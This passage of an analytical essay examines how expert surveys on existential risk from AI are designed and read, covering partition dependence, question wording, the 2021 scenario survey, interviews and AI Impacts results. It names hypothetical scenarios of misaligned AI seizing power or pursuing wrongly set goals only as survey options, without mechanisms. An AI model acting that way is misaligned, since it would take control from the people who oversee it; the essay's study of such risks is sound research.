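For the survey's question, which had six exclusive options, the mean seems the best choice for a single set of figures, because it sums to 100% when everyone answers and matches any answer that everyone agrees on. The quartiles should appear next to it, since the mean doesn't show how far apart people were. A commenter on the forum post cited data from Metaculus, a forecasting website, as showing that the median and pooled odds consistently do better than the mean on yes-or-no questions. But those questions had known outcomes to check the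 forecasts against, while the survey asked about the cause of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

More basically, analysts may be wrong to combine answers that differ this much. Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that difficulty in combining expert opinions is a warning sign. He was writing about climate policy, and thought analysts should respond by looking for other kinds of policy analysis rather than better ways to average the opinions.

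In 2023, Maxime Riché, a reader of the post, used the survey's scenario probabilities to compare fields of work. He concluded that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke doubted that the results could support such conclusions, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a field of work does not correspond to a single scenario. Riché answered that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort over several fields, and that it would justify setting the survey aside only if more reliable information were available.

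Riché is right that weak evidence can still be the best available, but his calculation treats the combined figures as one person's beliefs. Among the imaginary respondents, A puts 80% on misalignment and 5% on war, while D puts 20% and 60%, so they would rank the fields in opposite orders. The means (54% and 18%) put misalignment first, as A does, but make it only three times as likely as war, a ratio that none of the five respondents gave. Clarke recommended comparing specific plans instead, some of which may appeal to both A and D. For example, he expected certain kinds of improved cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

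## How the list of scenarios shapes the answers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five scenarios their respondents saw, and a different list might have produced different numbers. Psychologists have found that the probabilities people give depend on how a questionnaire divides up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. People also tend to give too little probability to a catch-all option such as "other scenarios".

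### Cars that won't start and a patient in pain

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the classic experiment. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. The psychologists showed college students a tree for a car that won't start and asked them to divide 100 delayed trips among the causes. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch labelled "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six causes and the same catch-all. All the students read that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

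*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how students judged the causes of a car failing to start when the tree of causes left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who saw the full tree gave those three causes and the catch-all, "all other problems", a combined 46.8%, including 7.8% for the catch-all. Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have given the catch-all 46.8%, but they gave it only about 16% and assigned the other 30 points or so to the causes still listed. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures in general were less likely, so a short list may lower estimates of the overall risk as well.

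Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, ran a similar experiment with 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and assigned probabilities totalling 100% to the possible diagnoses. A random half had a short list: gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease.

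"None of the above" on the short list covers the same illnesses as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list combined. Doctors gave those illnesses an average probability of 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. Naming the three extra diagnoses also lowered the average probability for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

### Why the list matters

One explanation comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

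support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Spelling out what a description covers usually increases people's support for it. Suppose a researcher's support for the five named AI scenarios adds up to 8 and her support for "other scenarios" is 2. She gives "other" a probability of 2/10, or 20%. If the questionnaire instead named several of those other scenarios, and her support for them and the remaining "other" category added up to 4, she would give the same possibilities a combined probability of 4/12, or 33%.

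Memory is part of the reason, since a list reminds people of things they had overlooked. But Redelmeier and colleagues also found the effect where forgetting was an unlikely explanation. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The outcomes were just stretches of time, so the physicians had probably paid too much attention to the one they were asked about.

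Respondents may have reasonably inferred that whoever wrote the list had reasons for including each item. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute but doubt that it explains everything. When they asked one group of medical students for the patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay and another for his chance of dying during it, the average answers were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, so simply asking about an outcome did not inflate its estimated probability. In the AI survey the inference would have been partly right, since Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had picked the scenarios that were most prominent in earlier discussions. But prominence is weak evidence of likelihood, especially when the respondents belong to the community that made the scenarios prominent.

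Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every option an equal share (the "ignorance prior") and then adjust too little for what they believe. Across five studies they found answers biased towards equal shares, and they argue that reminders, ambiguous categories and guesses about the researcher's intentions can't fully explain this. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

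Small changes of wording can produce the bias. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities and pulls answers towards 1/2, while asking whether the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven and pulls them towards 1/7. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested 603 Americans in repeats of several such experiments, first published in 2003. They found the effect in most of the scenarios, though it was weaker than in the originals, and found no consistent support for it in a question about a share price or in a bet on the same share. Partition dependence seems to be real, but its size in one questionnaire can't be assumed to hold in another.

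### Equal shares in the 2021 survey

The means for the survey's five named scenarios were 15% to 18%, close to the 16.7% that an even split over its six options would give each one. Most of this match comes from arithmetic, because six answers that sum to 100% average 16.7% whatever respondents believe. The mean for "other" was 25%, so the remaining five would have averaged 15% if everybody had answered every item, and skipped items pushed them up slightly. That leaves only the similarity of the five means to explain, which is what one would expect if respondents had started from equal shares and adjusted too little.

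The five scenarios may have received similar average shares because the experts thought them about equally likely, because the list drew the experts towards equal shares, or because strong opinions in different directions cancelled out. Cancellation must explain much of the similarity, since 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three options.

A simple formula gives a rough limit on how much the list can have mattered. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted combination of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that treats the possibilities alike. With *n* options and a weight *w* on the equal share, a simple version is

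answer = (1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × 1/*n*.

Even an option that the person considers impossible then gets *w*/*n*. If a respondent gave one of six options 5% or less, their *w* was therefore at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. This limit applies to the 77% of respondents who gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

If everyone had a *w* of 0.30, an average answer of 15% would imply an average underlying view of 14.3%, and an answer of 18% would imply 18.6%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five would be about 4 points in the underlying views, compared with 3 in the answers, so a pull of this size could not have hidden a clear favourite. It would have hidden some of the disagreement, though, because the mean absolute deviation of 13 points for takeover by a single system would imply about 19 points in the underlying views.

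The formula is crude, and people may not apply the same weight to all their answers. It is also hard to guess how large the weight would be for this group. They were specialists, and Fox and Clemen found less bias among people with more knowledge. But the group's median confidence was only 2 out of 6, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper that models probability judgments, predicts a stronger pull towards equal shares when people are less confident.

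The experiments also suggest that the 20% median for "other scenarios" may be too low, even though it is more than an equal share. If AI researchers behave like the students and the doctors, they would have given the unlisted dangers more in total had the questionnaire named some of them. The fault-tree experiment compared what students gave the catch-all with what they gave the same causes when those were listed, but no such comparison exists for the AI scenarios.

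### Splitting and merging the options

The list probably matters more for totals across several options. Three of the survey's six options were about misaligned AI, so a respondent with no opinion who treated all six as equally likely would have given misalignment 50%. Respondents' median total for misalignment was also 50%. The arithmetic doesn't require this match, although it could still be a coincidence.

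An imaginary researcher would, after careful thought, give 45% to misalignment, 20% to war, 15% to misuse and 20% to everything else. She answers according to the formula above with a *w* of 0.30. Misalignment accounts for three of the survey's six options, so an equal split would give it 50%, and her total for it is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 50% = 46.5%. If those three were merged into a single "misaligned AI" option, the list would have four options, and her answer would be 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 25% = 39%.

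Now suppose the list keeps the merged option but splits war into deliberate attack and accidental escalation, and misuse into misuse by governments and misuse by terrorists. The list again has six options, but only one is about misalignment.

| List | Misalignment | War | Misuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her considered view | 45% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| The survey's six options | 46.5% | 19% | 15.5% | 19% |
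| Misalignment merged, four options | 39% | 21.5% | 18% | 21.5% |
| Misalignment merged, war and misuse split, six options | 36.5% | 24% | 20.5% | 19% |

Her views haven't changed, but she puts misalignment 12 points ahead of war and misuse combined on the survey's list (46.5% against 34.5%) and 8 points behind them on the last list (36.5% against 44.5%). For somebody with no views at all, misalignment would fall from 50% to 16.7%. Fischhoff and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with their car diagrams, where students considered a branch more important when they saw it split into two.

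No list of scenarios is neutral, because there is no natural way to count the ways AI could go wrong. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. The AI survey did not do this. Takeover by a single system is a specific scenario, while "war" covers every conflict that AI could make catastrophic and "misuse" covers misuse by anyone from a lone terrorist to a dictator. If people judge scenarios more likely when they are described in more detail, this unevenness favoured the misalignment scenarios.

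A survey team could measure how much the list affects answers by randomly splitting the sample in half and giving each half a different list, as in the experiment with the Stanford doctors. If people who saw three options and people who saw one both gave misalignment about 50%, the list would not matter much. With 75 respondents whose answers varied this widely, though, only a large difference would have been distinguishable from chance.

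### Overlapping scenarios

Answers that sum to 100% make sense only if each catastrophe fits exactly one option, so two of the descriptions had "excluding cases where" clauses. One clause separated misuse from war, and the other excluded cases from the easy-to-measure scenario if takeover by a single system or the influence-seeking scenario also occurred.

The clauses rank some scenarios above others, so a catastrophe that fits two scenarios counts only under the higher-ranked one. A respondent might be sure that AI systems will chase measurable targets until people lose much of their influence, but also expect influence-seeking systems to take the rest. She should give the easy-to-measure scenario almost no probability, because the whole catastrophe counts under influence-seeking systems. Another respondent who thinks the easy-to-measure scenario is nonsense would give the same low answer,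 and readers can't distinguish the two views from the published results.

No clause covered other overlaps, such as the one between war and influence-seeking systems. If a cult deliberately builds an AI that hates humanity and it takes over the world, the catastrophe fits both intentional misuse of AI and takeover by a single system. Respondents who notice such an overlap may divide the probability between the two options, which again brings the answers closer to equal shares.

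### Which catastrophes counted

The survey's condition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. One reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this seems to include disasters in which AI plays no part. For example, if nobody has built human-level AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation, the catastrophe would count if a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war.

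Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who took the survey, remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The survey team replied that they had intended to include them, but that respondents might not have understood this and the instructions should have made it clear. They guessed that most respondents had not thought of these cases and that the results were probably not much distorted, but acknowledged that Filan's comment suggested the issue was "not irrelevant".

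The question matters most for the catch-all option, "other scenarios". The 2050 war meets the condition, but it doesn't fit the survey's war scenario, which requires that no catastrophe would have occurred without developments in AI. A respondent who took the condition literally would have to put the war under "other scenarios", along with engineered pandemics and any other disaster that a better AI could have stopped.

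Suppose a researcher sees an 8% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 4% chance of one that AI failed to prevent. If she counts only catastrophes caused by AI and attributes a quarter of that 8% to war, her answer for war is 25%. If she counts both types, war accounts for 2% out of 12%, so her answer falls to about 17%, and "other" gets at least 33% because it includes the catastrophes AI failed to prevent. Some of the probability given to "other" may therefore come from people who counted both types, and not from people who had an unlisted danger from AI in mind.

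Another commenter objected that the condition grouped together too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses. The survey team answered that in both cases different decisions about AI would have saved humanity, and that they wanted to know what people expected to go wrong, not what to do about it. This definition is consistent, but most readers will understand a catastrophe "due to AI" more narrowly. People who quote Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's figures in arguments about which dangers AI creates are probably assuming the narrower meaning.

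### Interviews with safety experts

An open question avoids some of these problems because experts can describe a catastrophe in their own terms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen.

Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common answer. Seven of the 17 accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. One of those two, the researcher Alex Turner, argued that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that misinterpret every request. He thought an AI might still take over, but because a human had asked it to. This would presumably count as misuse on the 2021 list, though the outcome might be much the same as in the misalignment scenarios.

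Several answers had no obvious place on that list. Nora Belrose gave takeover around a 1% chance. She was more worried that AI would concentrate wealth and power until extreme inequality became permanent, which she gave around a 5% chance. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, feared that societies would give AI systems roles in banking and law before those systems could reliably follow social and legal rules. People would then stop trusting the institutions that use them, and the economy might collapse and never recover. Another interviewee was mainly worried about misuse of AI models that anyone can download. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur, which would make it hard for survey respondents to divide probability between them.

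Four of the experts were very uncertain and expected a chain of events too complicated for a simple story to capture. McLean often had to push people to describe anything concrete. In a questionnaire, an expert with this view could give a large share to "other scenarios" without having a specific one in mind.

The counts don't show what share of the field holds each view. Seven people supported the takeover story, but the other ten did not necessarily reject it, because McLean did not cover every topic in every interview. He chose people partly for diversity of opinion and background, partly for seniority and partly because he could easily reach them. Everyone he asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, which he considered a particular problem because many of the interviewees criticised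 the institute. Its researchers have long argued for the takeover story, so including them might have raised the count.

McLean also changed his questions gradually as the interviews went on, and he warns that people understood them differently and that he did not control for framing effects. He refers readers to the 2021 survey for a more rigorous treatment of basically the same question. But his interviewees named the most likely route, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents gave a probability to each. A person who gives takeover 30% and five other routes 14% each would name takeover in an interview, even though she thinks the other five together are more than twice as likely to include the cause.

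### What AI researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) put an open question to a much larger and broader group (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). They emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 responses. They give the response rate as 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but 5,318 (5.3%) completed it. Most people in the final sample worked at universities or research organisations.

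O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Roughly 126 answers (3.4%) were about existential risk. The team sees these results as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers and concludes that researchers tend to view AI as a normal technology.

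Respondents were not given a list of scenarios, but the team sorted their answers into categories, and the choice of categories affects the ranking. The team counted existential risk (about 3%) separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One of the disempowerment answers describes humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the gradual scenarios that other researchers treat as existential. Together the five categories come to 12.0%, more than malicious use. The true combined share must be lower if some answers fell into several of the five, and some of these answers are too vague to count as worries about catastrophe ("I think the most interesting one is AGI").

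Merging categories can also raise the share of answers that concern how people use AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, the merged category received nearly 25% of the answers. Worries about how people use AI therefore remain well ahead however the categories are grouped, and that finding is more robust than the exact position of existential risk in the table.

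In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment. She also says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. Few of the people who wrote about misuse, she notes, said who would misuse AI, or how. A one-word answer might have referred to a careless employee or to a bioweapon. The UCL misuse category covers any incorrect or inappropriate use, intentional or not, so it can't be compared directly with the misuse scenario in the 2021 survey.

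### Naming a worry and giving a probability

The UCL figure is consistent with surveys in which AI researchers give extinction a substantial probability. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% and are all certain that AI will spread misinformation. If asked to name their single biggest worry, they might all say misinformation. The same views would then produce 0% for extinction in the open question and a median of 5% in the probability question.

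The reverse can happen too. If 10 of the 100 put extinction at 60% and named it as their main worry, while the other 90 thought it impossible, 10% would name it and the median probability would be zero. The open question measures how many people have a given main worry, while the probability question measures how likely they think an event is. A person's main worry also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might happen, and whether they have thought about it lately.

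The wording of the UCL question made this difference especially large, because it asked about AI in general and didn't mention catastrophe. People who wrote "jobs" weren't naming unemployment as the most likely route to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory asked members of the public in the US and the Netherlands to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Even though this question specified extinction, only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities, which describes that survey, points out that open questions pick up the threats that are "top of mind" and prevent people from choosing dangers they had never considered.

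When researchers ask about extinction directly, almost everyone answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of machine learning researchers, two types of question mentioned human extinction, and 97% and 95% of respondents answered some version of them. Asking directly is useful for learning what people think about a danger they don't usually discuss. But a respondent can give a number without having thought about the subject, and that number looks the same as one based on years of work. The 2021 survey's rule about skipping scenarios respondents had considered for less than an hour was a modest safeguard against this.

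Open questions have the opposite weakness, since people may leave out a danger they would take seriously if someone mentioned it. The Stanford doctors with the short list could have counted appendicitis under "none of the above", yet the longer list still changed the estimates. A researcher who leaves extinction out of a one-line answer may think it unlikely, may think it likely but distant, or may not have thought of it. A follow-up question asking the same researcher for the probability of extinction would separate these cases.

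## How wording and conditions change the numbers

AI Impacts has asked thousands of researchers, in several different wordings, how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the project, has run four rounds of the survey since 2016, polling people who publish at major AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round and lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. Most questions have stayed nearly the same. In each round, the team gives randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions, so a large gap between two groups' answers probably comes from the wording rather than from differences between the people in them.

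### Four ways to ask about extinction

In 2023 nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. The first, the "value question", is conditional on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) existing at some point. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The 2016 survey also included this question, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median for the worst outcome as 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the median was again 5% and the mean was 9%.

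The second question came near the end of the survey, had no HLMI condition, and existed in three versions. Each respondent saw only one of them. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| Version | Words that differed | 2022: respondents, median, mean | 2023: respondents, median, mean |
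|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing" | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances causing", with "within the next 100 years" at the end | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

The 100-year version had the lowest mean, as expected, because the general version also covers anything that happens within a century. Its mean was 1.8 points below the general version's. If real, that difference would imply that about a ninth of the risk is more than 100 years away, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

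### Between 38% and 51%

Grace and colleagues' most quoted result is that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% comes from the value question, while the shares for the three direct versions ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must belong to the control version, because the other two had medians of 5%, which would be impossible if more than half of respondents had answered 10% or more.

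The answers differ partly because respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in the value question, including "extremely bad", but estimate the probability of a single outcome in each direct question. Experiments on lists of options suggest that people who are unsure may drift towards 20% on the value question and 50% on a direct question.

Assuming that HLMI will exist should have raised the estimates. Suppose a researcher sees an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 10% chance of extinction if it does, and no chance of extinction from lesser AI. She should answer at least 10% to the value question, which assumes HLMI, and 0.8 × 10% = 8% to the general question. In the survey, the value question had the lower mean, 9% against 16.2%, even though its worst category can include disasters less severe than extinction. Respondents could consistently answer this way if they expect much of the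 danger to come from AI that falls short of HLMI, such as a tool that helps someone design a pathogen. The difference in format seems a likelier explanation for most of the gap.

The 10% cut-off also exaggerates small differences. People tend to give round numbers, so someone with a vague sense that the risk is about 7% will probably write 5% or 10%. A slight change in wording can then move their answer from 5% up to the 10% cut-off, although their opinion has barely changed.

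The choice of question also affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the worst outcome in the value question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean for the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Wording affected answers about timing far more. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but in 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. Answers also depended on whether people were asked for years or probabilities. The forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 17 years when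 people gave a year for each of several probabilities, and in 34 years when they gave a probability for each of several years.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found other answers that are hard to reconcile. For example, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and Mowshowitz objected that machines able to do everything better would already be vastly better on the first day. The word "vastly" leaves some room for disagreement, since a machine that narrowly beats people at every task would still count as HLMI. But respondents reasoning from one consistent picture of the future would be unlikely to put two such similar milestones 69 years apart, so many of them probably judged each question separately.

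The format can matter even more for people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw example odds for other rare events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues accept that their own respondents may show some of this effect, but think that expertise and practice with numbers might reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, so seeing a few examples of other rare events would be unlikely to lower the answers radically.

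### The narrower question with the higher answer

The control question had a higher median and a higher mean than the general question in both 2022 and 2023, even though it covers fewer outcomes. If humanity goes extinct because people can't control an advanced AI system, the case counts under both questions. But the general question also covers cases such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Extinction from uncontrolled AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so a researcher can't consistently give it a higher probability than extinction from AI overall.

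Nobody saw both versions, so the survey doesn't show any individual breaking the rule. The people who saw the control question may just have been more worried to begin with. Random assignment makes this a matter of luck, and the published standard deviations show how much luck it would take. In 2023 the two means were 3.2 points apart. The standard error of that difference, which is roughly the gap to expect from chance alone, is

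√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The actual gap was about 2.7 times as large, and chance would produce one like it less than once in 100 surveys. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that chance would produce one that size about once in 12 surveys. Luck is an unlikely explanation because both rounds had the same result.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the general question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. The new version added a remark about "unimpeded" AI progress and asked people to choose a range instead of writing a number. Its respondents had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they answered more than two years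 later. Any of these differences could have raised the answers. Because people were not randomly assigned to the two versions, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the audience.

Rounding explains part of the anomaly in the AI Impacts survey. If most respondents near the middle answer either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of all respondents answer 10% or more. On the control question 51.4% did, while on the general question, where the median was 5%, at most half could have. The doubled median therefore makes the difference between the two sets of answers look larger than it was.

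But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the means and the higher answers differed too. The control question had an interquartile range of 29 points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 29% or more. The general question had a range of 19 points and a median of 5%, so at most a quarter answered above 24%. The same is true of both rounds.

Another explanation is that the control question is more vivid. "Human inability to control" suggests the outline of a story, while "future AI advances" could cause extinction in many ways but doesn't bring any of them to mind. In the experiments with cars and patients, people gave more probability to causes when the list named them, and naming loss of control may have had the same effect. The 100-year version supports this explanation a little, because it also narrowed the general question, but with a date instead of a story, and its mean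 was lower.

Some respondents may also have misread the control question. It mentions human inability to control AI as though this were a fact, so people could read it as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that humans lose control and a 50% chance of extinction if they do. The right answer is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, but if she misread the question she would write 50%. If only 8 in 100 respondents held these views and made this mistake, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which equals the whole gap in 2023.

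Vividness and misreading both fit the published figures. If vividness explains them, answers to the general question may be too low because people overlook routes it covers. Misreading would instead mean that answers to the control question are too high. A simple way to learn more would be to show both questions together to a new random group. Respondents who noticed the conflict would have to change one answer, and their choice would show which they trusted less.

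### The 2024 round

AI Impacts published its most recent results, from its fourth survey round, in September 2026, but respondents gave their answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the main findings. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples.

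The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. Across all three direct versions, the mean for the 1,489 respondents was 18.2%. A probability of at least 10% was given by 51% of them, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Round numbers again partly explain why the median doubled. The published medians and shares imply that, across the three versions combined, between 44% and 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023. That share then rose by three to seven percentage points, which was enough to pass one half. The mean rose by about two points. Researchers seem to have become more worried during 2024, but by much less than a factor of two.

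The pooled figure doesn't show whether the control question still got higher answers than the general one. If the team split respondents as it had in 2023, with half getting the general question, the other two versions must have had a combined average of about 18.1%. The control question could have averaged 20% and the 100-year question 16%, or both could have averaged 18%.

### Eleven worrying scenarios

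In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern each of eleven specific scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In 2023, 1,345 people answered. The table shows the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For 2024, Portfolio gives one range, 69–72%, for three of the scenarios together.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
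| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has wrongly set goals | not in the top five | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | not in the top five | 43% |

Wrongly set goals, the survey's version of misalignment, ranked well below false information and below misuse by dangerous groups. A large minority of respondents still took them seriously. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 at least a third of respondents thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

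Grace and colleagues point out that people might rate a scenario as concerning because it is especially likely, because it would be especially disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. A concern rating therefore can't be read as a probability. Suppose two researchers agree that AI is certain to spread more false information, doing one unit of harm, and that there is a 5% chance of a misaligned system doing 1,000 units of harm. If the first goes by likelihood, he will be more concerned about false information. If the second multiplies probability by harm, she gets 1 for false information and 50 for misalignment, so she will be more concerned about misalignment.

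Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also rated each scenario separately, so someone could be extremely concerned about all eleven, whereas the shares in the 2021 survey had to total 100%. The results are therefore consistent, even though dangerous groups worried more people than misaligned AI did in the AI Impacts survey and the 2021 respondents attributed about half of the existential risk to misalignment. An attack with an engineered virus is also a good reason for concern even if humanity would recover from it.

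The ratings don't closely match the same survey's extinction answers either. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10% or more, but only 46% thought wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% said the same about AI that causes a catastrophe. Some respondents may expect extinction through misuse, or more than thirty years from now. Others may not have connected the two questions.

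### Critics and replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 round from researchers AI Impacts had invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer the invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them had an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

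About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replies to this kind of criticism in a methodology FAQ for AI Impacts. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. The team also paid respondents so that people with no special interest in the subject would take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few could have quit over the extinction questions.

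Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called this a particular interest. Among people who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so activists eager to fill in the survey can't have produced the median.

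The opposite bias is still possible if sceptics stayed away, as Dietterich did. The FAQ says that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have answered 0%, the true median would be the answer now at the 41st percentile. Grace reports that the answer at the 45th percentile is still 5%, so even then the median might not change much. The assumption is also too extreme, since most of those people had probably left before the third page, where extinction first came up. Mitchell's reason for not replying had nothing to do with her opinion of AI risk. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that most groups checked responded at similar rates. One exception in the FAQ is women, who took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made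 up only about a tenth of the researchers invited.

Dietterich also objected to questions that told people to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to them could be used to support alarming conclusions. His objection applies to the value question but not to the three direct versions, which don't contain the assumption. Those versions got higher answers, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. It could have had an indirect effect, because respondents had already spent several pages imagining HLMI before they reached the direct questions.

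Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also found it unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when it would exist, and thought that such vague ideas distracted people from more urgent problems. A total with no mechanism behind it does tell readers little about what respondents fear, but naming a mechanism would not necessarily lower the numbers. The control question comes closer to naming one than the general question does, and its answers were higher. A survey that asked about many mechanisms separately and added up the answers might well produce a higher total than van Erven would expect.

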